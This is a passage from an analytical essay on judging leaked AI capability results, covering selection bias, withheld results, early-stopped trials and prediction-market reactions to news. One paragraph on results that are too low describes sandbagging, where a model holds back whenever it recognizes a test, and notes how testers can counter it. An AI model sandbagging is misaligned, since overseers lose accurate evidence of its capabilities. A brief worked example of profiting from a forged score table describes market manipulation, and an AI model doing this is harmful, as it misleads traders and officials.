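| Attempts | At least one pass, with the capability | At least one pass, without it | Likelihood ratio | A prior of 10% becomes |
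|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 9 | 50% |
| 2 | 99% | 19% | 5.2 | 37% |
| 6 | almost 100% | 47% | 2.1 | 19% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 88% | 1.1 | 11% |

A forecaster rarely knows the number of attempts. If she thinks these four numbers are equally likely, she should average each column of passes, then divide one average by the other. The averages are 97% and 41%, so the ratio is 2.4 and the posterior is 21%. Averaging the four final probabilities instead would give 29%, which is too high because it ignores that a pass is evidence of many attempts.

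Even if most flattering results never leak, the ratio stays the same as long as the chance of a leak is the same in both cases. If one in ten leaks, the 90% and 45% become 9% and 4.5%, and the ratio is still 2. The ratio changes if the decision to leak depends on the truth. An employee who has also seen the model do something dangerous outside the tests is probably more willing to risk her job by leaking, which raises the ratio. The ratio falls if a promoter with nothing else to show for a weak model is especially keen to release one lucky score.

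### The best of many attempts

Most leaked tables contain scores rather than passes and failures, and picking the highest score inflates it by an amount we can calculate. Treat each score as the model's true level plus a random error. The highest of *n* errors is below *x* only if all *n* are, so if each error has probability *F*(*x*) of being below *x*, the highest has probability *F*(*x*)^*n*. When the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the highest of 10 is on average about 1.5 standard deviations too high, the highest of 20 about 1.9, and the highest of 100 about 2.5.

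If a model's true score on a benchmark is 60%, with a standard deviation of 3 points from one run to the next, the best of 10 runs will average 64.6% and the best of 20 will average 65.6%. A reader who knows how many runs there were can subtract the expected excess, but if there could have been anywhere from 1 to 100, the right correction could be anywhere from 0 to 7.5 points.

For some dangerous capabilities, however, forecasters should look at the best attempt. If a model breaks into a well-defended network in one of every 20 attempts on average, an attacker who can automate the attempts has a 64% chance of getting in within 20. Luck is much less likely to produce a working attack than to raise a score on a multiple-choice test. The forecaster should therefore treat the success as real, but she still needs to know how many attempts there were, because the number indicates how expensive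 the attack would be.

### When selection helps

A hand-picked result can be more informative than a random one. In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) compared an evaluator who sees one random observation with one who sees the highest of *k* observations and knows *k*. They proved that the second evaluator makes better decisions when the noise is normally distributed.

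Selecting the highest of several normally distributed scores raises the result by a predictable amount, which the evaluator can subtract, and makes it less variable. If a single score has a standard deviation of 1, the highest of ten has a standard deviation of about 0.59, because the upper tail of the bell curve is so thin that even the largest upward error among ten is seldom very far out. Seeing all ten scores would still be better, since their average has a standard deviation of only 0.32.

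Thicker upper tails reverse the result. With exponential noise, where very large errors are much more common, the standard deviation of the highest of ten scores rises from 1 to about 1.24, and the evaluator would have learned more from a score picked at random. With Gumbel noise, which falls between the two cases, selection shifts every score upwards by the same amount and neither helps nor harms.

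AI tests probably produce both kinds of noise. Random variation in a score averaged over hundreds of questions should be close to normally distributed. But contamination, where test questions appear in the training data, can greatly inflate one score and leave the rest unchanged. Someone who picks the most striking result from a long table may well pick the contaminated one.

The favorable result also depends on knowing *k*, or being able to infer it from the sender's incentives. Di Tillio and colleagues cite the French *agrégation*, a competitive examination for teachers in which candidates draw two subjects at random and choose the one they prefer. The jury knows that each candidate had two options, but the reader of a leak is not told how many tables the leaker looked at.

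Selecting results by a cutoff is worse than selecting the maximum. Di Tillio and colleagues found that truncation, where the evaluator sees only observations on one side of a fixed cutoff, does harm even when the noise is normally distributed. Leaks resemble this case if they surface whenever a score is high enough to make news. Every leaked score, from a strong or a weak model, will then be above the cutoff, so the two kinds of model will look more alike than they should.

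### What silence means

A reader can also learn from the results that are missing. The classic argument is that silence should count heavily against the sender. Di Tillio and colleagues trace it to 1981 work by the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. Suppose a developer wants to look good and has a score that it can withhold but not falsify. Everyone knows this, and knows that the score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If readers assume that a silent developer scored 50, any developer with more than 50 will publish. Readers then realize that the silent ones are all at 50 or below and assume 25, so those above 25 publish too. This process, which economists call unraveling, continues until only a developer with a score of zero has nothing to gain by publishing.

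The argument fails if readers aren't sure that the score exists. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) makes this point about company managers, since a manager with bad news can pass for one who has no news. If there is a 50% chance that the developer has run the test, unraveling stops at a score of about 41. Developers with lower scores stay silent, and readers who hear nothing are right to assume 41. Of the silent developers, 71% have no score and would average 50 if tested, while the other 29% are hiding scores that average about 21. Raising the chance that a score exists to 90% lowers the stopping point to 24, so developers can hide less. *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023) finds that managers still reveal only sufficiently good news when investors have private information of their own.

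An anonymous leaker may have seen only one page, so missing results are weak evidence against the leaker's claim. They are stronger evidence when the source is a developer known to have run the full set of tests. If a law requires developers to run a test by a certain date, readers know that a result exists after that date, so a developer's silence is informative even if no one requires publication.

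The reader must also work out which result the sender would want to hide. A company promoting a coding product wants high scores, so a missing coding score suggests a poor one. The same company may want a low hacking score because a high one could trigger safeguards. In that case, a missing hacking score suggests that the model did well.

### Ignoring what is missing

These arguments assume that readers think about results they haven't seen, and many people don't. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) found that senders in a sender-receiver game disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Many receivers were not skeptical enough of the silence unless they got repeated feedback. Senders accurately predicted, on average, what receivers would do, so they had a good idea of how much they could get away with withholding.

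In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) tested whether people correct for missing evidence when they know exactly why it is missing. In a laboratory experiment, a computer drew six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating their average. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them every remaining number on the side they had guessed, and added numbers from the other side only if there were fewer than three. Participants read instructions explaining all this and had to pass a quiz on it before they could begin.

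In one round the first number was 150, and the computer then showed 110, 150 and 110. The four visible numbers average 130. But a participant who had guessed "above" could infer that the two missing numbers were below 100 and would average about 70, which lowers the estimate to 110. A control group of 38 people, who saw a 70 in place of each missing number, gave a median answer of 110. The 74 people who had to infer the missing numbers gave a median of 120, halfway between 110 and the 130 they would get by ignoring the missing numbers.

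Participants varied widely around the median. Across three versions of Enke's experiment, 150 participants were not close to the rational answer, and 51 of them behaved almost exactly as though the missing numbers did not exist. Feedback on six earlier estimates did not help. An on-screen hint to remember the numbers they could not see cut the error by about half, which suggests that many people had never thought of those numbers. When Enke made the arithmetic harder without making the missing numbers harder to infer, more people forgot them. Reading a leaked table with 40 rows and several footnotes is at least as demanding as that arithmetic.

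*Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) also found strong evidence of selection neglect in an investment game where players learned from other people's outcomes. The neglect was more severe when the other players were more sophisticated. Leakers and marketing departments that understand their audience may have a similar advantage.

### One source heard many times

People also tend to count one piece of evidence several times when it reaches them by several routes. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, asked participants to estimate an unknown quantity from the signals of four equally reliable computers. In one round the signals were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the best estimate was their average, 7.75. One group saw those four numbers. The other saw the first computer's 12, along with the average of that 12 and each of the other signals, which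 gave 10.5, 11 and 6.

The second group had the same information, since anyone who knows the 12 can work out the other signals from the averages. But a person who averages the four messages counts the 12 in every one and gets 9.88. The second group's median answer was 9.1, compared with 8 in the first group. The two groups' answers differed significantly in nine rounds out of ten. On a scale where 0 means full correction and 1 means taking the messages at face value, the typical participant scored 0.68 with overlapping messages and 0.05 with separate signals.

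Tripling the payments made people work longer but did not reduce the error. Simplifying the problem to two computers and one go-between essentially eliminated it, and most people also answered correctly when they had to work with both formats. They could do the arithmetic but had trouble noticing that they needed to.

Suppose five news outlets report the same leaked table, and the table has a likelihood ratio of 2. A reader who starts at 10% should move to 18%, but one who treats the reports as independent would multiply the odds by 2 five times, or 32 in all, and move to 78%. Most of Enke and Zimmermann's participants were students working alone, so the experiment doesn't establish that professional forecasters or large markets make the same mistake.

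### Trials that stopped early

Medical researchers have measured how selection affects results that matter. Those running a clinical trial often look at the data partway through and may stop the trial if the treatment already appears to work. They are more likely to stop when chance has made the treatment look better than it is.

*Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 trials that had stopped early with 424 others on the same 63 questions. On average, the relative risk (the risk of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it) in the trials that stopped early was 0.71 times the figure in the others. If the other trials showed a 20% reduction in risk, those that stopped early would typically show 43%, and if the others showed no reduction, those that stopped early would typically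 show 29%. For 39 of the questions, the other trials combined did not show a significant benefit. Large gaps occurred when the trials that stopped early had recorded fewer than 500 events, such as deaths or heart attacks.

Several statisticians objected to the comparison. Berry, Carlin and Connor (2010), in *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit*, argued that it sorted trials by their results, which itself created a difference between the groups. Trials with good luck go into one group, leaving the other with worse luck than average. In reply, Bassler and two co-authors pointed to a second comparison, which pooled all the trials on each question and gave a ratio of 0.85. The true exaggeration is probably between the two figures.

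The objection is a good one against the estimate of 0.71, but it does not reassure anyone who reads leaks, because leakers do sort by result. In the same exchange, Steven Goodman and two other statisticians made the related point that dropping the early trials from an average would also introduce a bias, because the remaining trials would be the less lucky ones. A forecaster who ignores every leak and counts only the dull official results makes the same mistake. The statisticians recommended shrinking a striking estimate towards the size of effect that other studies make plausible.

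A simulation avoids the dispute because the true effect is known. Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, simulated a million trials, of which about 47,000 met the rule for stopping early. In those trials, the median reduction in risk appeared to be 55% but was really 39%. The results were too favorable in 89% of cases, but they usually had the direction of the effect right, since the treatment was harmful in fewer than 1%.

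The typical exaggeration also depended on the prior, rising from about 15 percentage points to 24 when Liu and Garrison assumed that fewer drugs work well. By the same logic, a leak about a capability that nobody expected needs a larger correction than one that continues a trend. More data helped more than anything else, and the exaggeration was only about two points in very large trials that stopped early. A score based on thousands of varied tasks therefore needs a smaller correction than one based on thirty, if the leaks are otherwise equally credible. Trials have written plans and real patients, while a leaked table can be forged, and nobody knows whether results in AI leaks are exaggerated by a similar amount.

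### Results that are too low

So far the correction has mostly lowered estimates, but a reported result can also understate what a model can do. The most common reason is that the testers didn't try very hard to find the right prompts and tools.

Suppose a model with the capability fails a thorough test only 20% of the time, while a model without it fails 95% of the time. A failure then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.21 and lowers the probability that the model has the capability from a prior of 10% to about 2%. If the test is hurried and a capable model fails it 80% of the time, with the other rate still at 95%, the ratio is about 0.84 and a failure lowers the probability only to about 9%. A headline that the model "failed the test" would be accurate in both cases.

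A developer that wants to avoid a trigger also has a reason to pick low scores. The lowest of ten normally distributed scores is, on average, 1.5 standard deviations below the true level, and the highest is 1.5 above it. The same company might therefore overstate a model's skill at office work and understate its skill at hacking without making up any scores.

Redaction can have a similar effect. A company that cuts whatever would help competitors, as Anthropic did with METR's October assessment, will tend to remove signs of its biggest advances, so the public report may look less alarming than the full one. But the same cuts could also remove evidence of failures, so a reader who knows only that something is missing should widen her uncertainty range before she changes her best estimate.

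A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If it has a reason to appear weak, it could do this whenever it recognizes a test. Repeating the test helps average out random errors, but if the model holds back every time, the results will be consistent and still too low. Testers have to change the conditions, for example by training the model further on the task or by studying how it behaves in ordinary work.

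An alarming leak from inside a company can correct for some of these biases. If the official tests were hurried and an employee reports that the model did far better with proper tools, her account may be closer to the truth than the published score, even though she chose which result to report.

### What to ask about a leak

*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a standard guideline for reporting trials in medical journals, recommends that authors state why a trial stopped early, who made the decision and what part the funder played in it. *Randomized trials stopped early for benefit* (Montori, Devereaux and colleagues, 2005) found that reports of 94% of 143 such trials omitted at least one important detail, such as the planned number of patients or whether a rule had guided the decision to stop.

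A forecaster could ask similar questions about a leaked result:

- How many tests, settings and attempts could the source choose from?
- Would the source have released anything if the result had been dull?
- Does the source have the missing results, and which kind would it prefer to hide?
- Do other reports of the claim have evidence of their own, or do they all go back to this one?
- How hard did the testers try to get the model to succeed, and could it tell that it was in a test?
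- How did similar models do on the same tasks?

Most of the answers will be guesses, but they are still worth writing down as two probabilities: the chance of seeing this report if the claim is true, and the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. Other people can then dispute the guess that matters most. If the second probability could plausibly be anything from 10% to 80%, the forecaster should give a range for the conclusion too. For example, if the first probability is 90%, a prior of 10% would become anything from 11% to 50%.

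Better data could replace the guesses, and the log of claims suggested earlier for officials is a start, but a list of leaks is not enough to calculate a likelihood ratio. Suppose testers eventually examine 200 combinations of a model and a capability and find the capability in 20 of them. There had been leaked claims of the capability in 12 of those 20 cases, and in 54 of the 180 where it was absent. The chance of a leak was 60% when the capability was present and 30% when it was absent, so the ratio is 2. From the log alone, a forecaster would learn only that 12 of the 66 leaks, or 18%, were right. That is useful for judging the next leak of the same kind, but a forecaster who starts from a different prior needs the ratio, which she can't calculate without knowing about the 134 cases in which nothing leaked.

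To estimate how much leaked scores are inflated, researchers would need to compare each one with a later independent result for the same version of the model under the same settings. They could get the number of attempts from a register in which developers must record tests before running them. Even then, the figures would stay rough for years. With 12 correct leaks out of 66, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 29%, and researchers would need separate counts for insiders' accounts, leaked tables and company announcements.

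## Whether markets and forecasters overreact to early news

The participants in Enke's experiments worked alone, and many of them forgot about the numbers they couldn't see. A market may do better, because anyone who notices that a price is too high can make money by selling. But it may do worse if most of its traders have read the same leak and are watching each other.

An official who uses prices needs to know whether markets more often overreact or underreact to early news. In the invented case, the contract rose from 10 cents to 50 within an hour. If such jumps are usually too big, she should adjust the price down or wait for it to settle, and a trigger tied to the price should do the same. If they are usually too small, the true probability is already above 50%, and waiting only adds latency.

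### How to recognize an overreaction

A price that jumps and then falls back may still have been right. Suppose a contract pays $1 if testers find the capability, and 50% is the correct estimate given the leaked table. In half of such cases the price will rise to $1, and in the other half it will fall to zero even though the traders made no mistake.

The proper test for overreaction is whether a forecast's later changes are predictable on average. An unbiased forecast already reflects everything the forecaster knows, including how often past leaks disappointed, so its later changes should average zero whatever its latest change was. If 100 contracts that could each pay $1 jump from 10 cents to 50 and only 40 pay out, the price should have stopped at 40 cents, and traders overreacted by a quarter of the jump. If 60 pay out, traders underreacted.

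Economists often run the test as a regression:

outcome − forecast = *a* + *b* × (latest change in the forecast)

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A negative *b* indicates overreaction and a positive *b* underreaction. In the example with 40 payouts, the average error is −0.10 after a change of 0.40, so *b* is −0.25 if *a* is zero. The test needs many cases, chosen without regard to how they turned out. The best-known stories about leaks and markets don't meet that condition, though they do show how prices moved.

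### The exit polls of 2004

On the day of the 2004 US presidential election, the betting exchange TradeSports offered a contract that paid $10 if George W. Bush won. *Partisan Impacts on the Economy* (Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) tracked the contract's price every ten minutes, along with the price of futures on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

At noon Eastern time, the contract implied that Bush had about a 55% chance of winning. Around 3 p.m., exit polls (interviews with people who had just voted) leaked and pointed to a win for his opponent, John Kerry. Bush's price dropped by 12 percentage points between 3 and 4 p.m. and eventually reached 30%, while the S&P futures lost nearly 1%. Once officials began counting votes, it became clear that the exit polls were wrong. By midnight Bush's price was 95%, and the futures had risen by about 1.5% from their low.

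The fall in Bush's price from 55% to 30% doesn't prove that traders overreacted, even though he won. It means they treated the leak as about three times as likely to appear if Bush was losing as if he was winning, which is a fairly cautious reading of a poll that many people trusted. Candidates priced at 30% should win three times in ten, and this may have been one of those times. To show that traders overreacted, someone would have to look at many leaked exit polls and find that the candidates the polls favored won less often than the prices implied. Traders did have one recent reason to doubt the poll, because exit polls had similar trouble in 2000, according to Snowberg and colleagues.

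Two markets with different traders also moved in the same direction that afternoon. Both were responding to one set of faulty interviews, so their agreement was not independent evidence. The interviews misled the TradeSports market even though it was competitive, with more than $3.5 million traded in contracts on Bush and Kerry that day and night.

### LK-99

The case for overreaction is stronger in the markets on LK-99. In July 2023 a group of Korean researchers posted a paper claiming that this compound superconducts, or carries electricity without resistance, at room temperature. Other laboratories tried to reproduce the result, and traders bet on whether they would succeed.

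In *LK-99 as a cautionary tale for prediction markets*, the writer and neuroscientist Erik Hoel traced the market's prices. On July 25, a tweet about the LK-99 paper began to spread, eventually reaching 30 million views. A market opened the same day on Manifold, a site that uses play money, and briefly touched almost 90%, perhaps because few people were trading. It settled down, then reached 66% at 11 p.m. on July 31, eight minutes after the person who posted the first tweet linked to a new theoretical paper and called it huge. Hoel guesses that effectively none of the bettors could understand the theoretical paper.

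Play money does not explain the high prices, because they also appeared in real-money markets. Prices on Polymarket and Kalshi reached the 40s to 50s, according to the blogger Scott Alexander in *Mantic Monday 8/28/23* (2023), and fell to between 5 and 10 by late August, after the replications had failed.

In *Surely Nobody’s Going To Rig A US Election To Make A Buck*, written on July 31, Alexander was heartened that two large markets agreed to within a percentage point. He also changed his mind, concluding four weeks later that the traders had followed the media rather than the experts. The best physicists he knew had been skeptical all along. The largest bets against LK-99 on Manifold came from people with strong forecasting records, and Alexander made $30 betting against it too.

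The wording of the question also mattered. Most markets were on whether any replication would succeed. Metaculus' *Will the first independent replication attempt confirm the discovery of room-temperature* (2023) set a harder condition, and the community forecast was 10%. Alexander thought Metaculus users were otherwise about as optimistic as everyone else.

Claims of room-temperature superconductors appear regularly and usually fail. If one in 50 held up, a price of 50 cents would require evidence with a likelihood ratio of 49, and traders had a paper, a video and some theory. Hoel also points to a similar claim from March 2023, which had passed peer review at *Nature*. It deserved a higher price than LK-99, but its thinly traded markets never gave it consistently high odds. LK-99 got more attention, which is not evidence that a claim is true. Even so, people tell the LK-99 story because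 the claim failed, and they are less likely to retell cases where a price jumped on a viral post that proved right.

### Larger samples

Takeover rumors are the closest thing to AI leaks that researchers have studied in bulk. In *Rumor Has It* (2015), Kenneth Ahern and Denis Sosyura collected 501 takeover rumors from the press, about a third of which came true. On the day a rumor first appeared, the target's shares rose by an average of 4.3% more than market movements would explain. Over the next ten days they gave back 1.4 percentage points, about a third of that gain. Investors were therefore right to react, but they overreacted. Ahern and Sosyura also found that rumors about famous companies were less accurate, and that investors did not fully allow for this. That finding is relevant to AI leaks because most of them are about famous companies.

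Markets on company earnings show a similar pattern, though less clearly. Gómez-Cram, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Financial Prediction Markets*, studied 299 Polymarket contracts that paid $1 if a company's earnings beat the analysts' average forecast. They ran the regression above on price changes between three days and one day before the announcement and found a *b* of −0.45. A price that had risen by 10 points was therefore about 4.5 points too high, compared with one that hadn't moved. When they measured the change from five days before instead, *b* shrank to −0.31 and was no longer statistically significant.

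Part of this effect may be noise in the prices. If a stray trade raises the last price by 10 points, the latest price change is 10 points higher and the outcome is 10 points lower relative to the price, which is the same pattern overreaction would produce. These markets were noisy, with an average of only $23,000 traded per contract. Gómez-Cram and colleagues acknowledge the problem.

In football betting, underreaction is more common. Choi and Hui (2012), in *The Role of Surprise*, examined bets placed during 2,017 matches on the exchange Betfair and compared the odds after the first goal with the final results. They defined the surprise *s* as the other team's chance of winning just before the goal, minus the scoring team's chance. Two minutes after the goal, the error in the market's estimate that the scoring team would win was:

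true log odds − market log odds = 0.157 − 0.385 *s*

Bettors reacted too little to ordinary goals and slightly too much to very surprising ones. The switch came at an *s* of about 0.41, where *s* is the conceding team's chance of winning before the goal minus the scoring team's. For example, if a favorite with a 60% chance scores against a team with a 15% chance, *s* is −0.45, and a market price of 80% for the favorite should be about 85%. If an underdog with a 10% chance scores against a team with a 70% chance, *s* is 0.60, and a market price of 40% for the underdog should be about 38%.

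The evidence for overreaction is weaker than the evidence for underreaction. When Choi and Hui counted wins after surprising goals, they had too few matches to rule out chance, and they found the effect only with more elaborate models. Both errors largely disappeared within about five minutes. Betting against them two minutes after each goal would have made 2.8% after commission, but waiting six minutes would have made no reliable profit.

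Prices in election markets can get worse after news without overshooting. Brown, Reade and Vaughan Williams (2019), in *When are prediction market prices most informative?*, studied 952,141 trades on Intrade around the release of Gallup's opinion polls at 1 p.m. They regressed outcomes on prices, which should give a slope of 1 if prices are well calibrated. The slope was normally 1.24, rose to 1.37 in the hour after a poll, and fell to 1.31 in the next. A slope above 1 means that likely events happened even more often than their prices implied, so the prices were not extreme enough. Less experienced traders had reacted more to a poll's release than to its findings, and experienced traders arrived about an hour later.

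Brown and colleagues suggest that forecasters might ignore the market just after important news. The small change in slope is weak support for this, since the slope was already 1.34 in the hour before the release. The number of trades also makes the result look more certain than it is, because thousands of trades on the same election share one outcome.

A slow response can be sensible. In *Bayesian Learning and the Pricing of New Information*, Lee and Moretti found that Intrade prices in the 2008 presidential race lagged large swings in the polls by several days. They calculated what a trader should have paid if changes in the polls tended to fade slowly. The resulting prices were close to the actual ones, so traders may have been right to wait and see which swings would last.

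The size of an initial price jump doesn't indicate whether the jump will last. Tsang and Yang (2026), in *Political Shocks and Price Discovery in Prediction Markets*, examined Polymarket trading around three events of the 2024 campaign. The price of a Trump victory contract rose by about 11 cents at its peak both after his debate with Joe Biden and after the attempt to assassinate him. Only 2 cents of the rise remained four hours after the debate, while the rise after the shooting persisted. When Biden left the race, people traded very heavily in both directions, but the price fell by no more than about 4 cents.

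Tsang and Yang attribute the reversal after the debate largely to temporary buying pressure. They study only three events, and other news followed quickly. For example, Elon Musk endorsed Trump 34 minutes after the shooting, so his endorsement may have caused part of the lasting rise.

No single discount fits all these markets. If the official thinks her case most resembles a takeover rumor, she could take a third off the 40-cent jump and use 37% instead of 50%. She can do this immediately. Waiting is worthwhile only if she expects new information or has no idea how large the bias is.

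### Weak signals and strong ones

These studies may disagree partly because the news they examined differed in strength. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Ned Augenblick, Eben Lazarus and Michael Thaler gave people evidence of varying strength and compared their conclusions with Bayes's rule. Participants changed their beliefs too much when the evidence was weak and too little when it was strong. Earlier experiments had mostly used strong evidence, which is why psychologists had long described people as too conservative in updating their beliefs.

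This happens because people perceive the strength of evidence only roughly, so they treat every piece as closer to typical than it is. Suppose a person considers a likelihood ratio of 3 typical and acts on the geometric mean of 3 and the true ratio (the square root of their product).

| True likelihood ratio | Ratio the person acts on | A prior of 10% should become | It becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
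| 1.2 | 1.9 | 12% | 17% |
| 3 | 3 | 25% | 25% |
| 27 | 9 | 75% | 50% |

If traders behave like this, they will overreact to an anonymous score table and underreact to an official finding backed by working attacks. A trigger based on price movements would then be too sensitive to rumors and too slow to respond to real evidence. Augenblick and colleagues found smaller errors among more experienced and sophisticated participants, which fits the arrival of the veterans on Intrade.

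The weakness of the evidence doesn't explain every overreaction. A goal by an underdog is more surprising than a goal by a favorite, but it isn't weaker evidence. Choi and Hui think surprising events attract more attention. An AI leak can be both weak evidence and surprising, in which case both explanations predict overreaction.

### Forecasts of AI progress

By contrast, when Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he found that most people had expected too little progress. The public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions) were furthest off. AI researchers did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and a reader would have done well to allow six to 18 months for what they promised in six.

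Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd was more bullish than most, but he predicted that the top score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, would reach only 32% by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September.

Forecasters look more accurate in other assessments. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared a survey's median forecasts with the scores at the end of that year. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, the figures were 60% and 72.6%. For Cybench, a test of hacking skills, they were 62% and 82%. Forecasters underestimated progress on all three benchmarks, by the widest margin on hacking, the capability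 that worries governments most.

*Mantic Monday 8/28/23* quotes an earlier review by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt of the first two years of AI forecasting. Steinhardt judged that he and the Metaculus crowd had done best and were well calibrated, while superforecasters had probably underpredicted progress. Underestimation is therefore common but not universal. These forecasts are also less independent than they look, because one unexpectedly fast year makes everyone's forecasts too low on every benchmark.

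### How both can be true

Forecasters can overreact to individual leaks and still underestimate the trend, because the two errors concern different questions. A rumor is usually about one model, one skill and one date. Suppose ten rumors appear in a year, each about a different model having the same capability, and each has an independent 20% chance of being true. A skeptic who dismisses them all can expect to be right about eight of them. But there is an 89% chance that at least one is true, so she will probably be wrong if she concludes that no model will have the capability that year.

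Whether forecasters seem to overreact also depends on the period measured. Suppose they expect a benchmark score of 40% at the end of the year, and the actual score will be 70%. Each month a leak raises their forecast by five points, and over the next week it falls by three. After 12 months the forecast is 64%. Someone who looked only at the week after each leak would find overreaction every time, even though the forecasts were below the final score all year.

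In Bayesian terms, a forecaster who underestimates the trend starts with a prior that is too low, and one who overreacts to a leak uses a likelihood ratio that is too high. These errors can cancel. The invented market's move from 10% to 50% implies a likelihood ratio of 9. If the prior should have been 20% and the ratio 4, then 50% was still correct, and an official who had read about takeover rumors and marked the price down to 37% would have made the estimate worse. She should correct both the prior and the reaction, or leave both alone.

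Todd's figures show that a forecaster who starts from the average opinion of a year ago is probably starting too low, but they don't show that markets underreact to leaks.

### Manipulators and insiders

Some people trade to move the price. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulates an election market in which ordinary traders receive noisy information and one rich trader, a "whale", has a biased opinion. The whale could shift the price temporarily, in proportion to its share of the money and the size of its bias. If a whale had 20% of the money and overrated a candidate by 30 points, it would move the price by roughly 6 points, which is also what Wolfers and Zitzewitz's wealth-weighted average implies. The distortion lasted longer when other traders learned slowly or copied the market price.

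Simulations depend on their assumptions, and in real markets it is hard to tell whether a large trader is well informed. Smart and colleagues mention a French trader who bet $45 million on Trump on Polymarket in 2024 and temporarily pushed up Trump's odds. Trump won, so the trader may have been better informed than the rest of the market. Older exchanges such as PredictIt, which capped positions at $3,500 per market, limited such influence. Kalshi has announced that it can handle individual trades of up to $100 million. A few thousand dollars might be enough to move the price of a contract on an obscure AI capability.

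Overreaction makes manipulation more profitable, so a market known to overreact gives people a financial incentive to invent leaks. Someone could buy 5,000 contracts at 10 cents for $500, post a forged score table, and sell at 50 cents for $2,500. Traders would only have to believe the table until the contracts were sold. The actual profit would be smaller, because the purchases would raise the price and the sales would lower it.

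Insiders, by contrast, make prices more accurate, because they trade on what they know. A contract on an AI model's release date is an obvious temptation, since hundreds of employees may know the date. Their trades come at the expense of whoever takes the other side, and also leak what they know to anyone watching the price.

*A Manifold market leaked the AI extinction statement* reports that on May 20, 2023, a user called Quinesweeper, who already knew that another well-recognized statement on AI risk was coming, created three markets asking whether one would appear by the end of May, June or July. Ten days later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement, signed by the heads of leading AI companies, that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The question was so specific that its existence was a clue that a statement was coming, whatever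 the market price.

If the market price rises before a table appears, with no public news to explain it, someone may have inside information or may be preparing to post a forged table. The official cannot tell which from the price, but she has a good reason to call the developer.

### Policies tied to a price

If a government skipped this investigation and made the price itself a trigger, traders would have to predict the government's response as well as the capability. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (2010), by Philip Bond, Itay Goldstein and Edward Simpson Prescott, analyzes this problem as it applies to bank supervisors and company directors.

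Suppose a developer's shares are worth $100 if its new model is safe. If the model is dangerous, they are worth $60 when nobody intervenes and $90 when the government forces an early repair. The government promises to intervene whenever the price drops below $80. Investors now learn that the model is dangerous. If they sell until the price is $60, the government will step in and the shares will be worth $90. But if the price is $90, the government will do nothing and the shares will be worth only $60. No price is consistent with both the danger and the rule, so the government can no longer learn from the price whether the model is dangerous.

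A contract on an AI capability can have more than one stable price. Suppose traders agree there is a 30% chance that a model can break into well-defended networks. If it can, outside testers would find the capability a third of the time without an urgent test and 90% of the time with one. A contract that pays a dollar if they find it is therefore worth 10 cents without the test and 27 cents with it. If the government orders a test whenever the price is above 25 cents, both prices are stable, even though traders have the same opinion of the model in both cases. A manipulator who pushes the price above 25 cents triggers the test and makes their own bet more valuable.

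Bond and colleagues found that prices are most useful to decision makers who also have good information of their own. An official with worrying test results could intervene even when the shares are at $90, so $90 would be the right price for a dangerous model. She can reasonably respond to a price by logging a claim or asking the developer for data, since these steps barely affect the contract's value, but she should not restrict a model on the basis of a price alone.

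### How to test markets on AI leaks

Nobody has run the test for overreaction on a proper sample of AI leaks. Researchers would have to decide in advance which leaks to include, for example every claim reported by at least two news outlets about an unreleased model from one of five named developers. Otherwise they will leave out dull leaks that proved correct, because failed claims like LK-99 are easier to remember.

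They would also need forecasts from before each leak, but nobody knows when one will come. The solution is to keep identically worded questions open on a list of capabilities and store the forecasts every hour with a time stamp. After a leak, researchers could compare the forecast from an hour before with those from an hour, a day, a week and a month after, and finally with what independent testers found. Share prices, such as those of security companies after the leak about Anthropic's Mythos, are a poor substitute because there is no correct answer to check them against.

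The study would take a long time because it would need many resolved outcomes. If prices stand at 50% after a leak and the right figure is 40%, the share of yes outcomes among 25 yes-or-no questions would have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, so chance could easily hide the difference. With 100 questions, the standard deviation drops to 5 points, which is barely enough. Researchers could learn about short-lived overreaction sooner by averaging the price changes over the week after each leak. If these changes typically vary by 15 points, 25 leaks would give the average to within about 3 points either way, though a reversal within the week would not show whether the final price was right.

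AI forecasters could provide much of the data. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that they now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, whereas hiring a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. On the day of a leak, researchers could give one copy of a forecasting system all the public news and another copy the same news without the leak. The difference between the two forecasts would measure the leak's effect directly. Researchers would have to run this test at the time of the leak, because a later model may have learned the outcome in training.

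Such an experiment would reveal the biases of AI forecasters, which may differ from those of human traders. A hundred copies of one system are also closer to one forecaster than to a hundred. The researchers would therefore still need market prices and human forecasts for the same leaks.

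## How early claims about AI capabilities have turned out

Until somebody runs such a study, forecasters have to learn from individual cases. For each one, they can ask what the first claim was, who chose the evidence, how people reacted, what later checks found and how long the checks took. Often a claim can't be judged simply true or false, because it may be right about the model a company tested but wrong about the one it released. It may also be wrong about both models but right about what would happen a year later.

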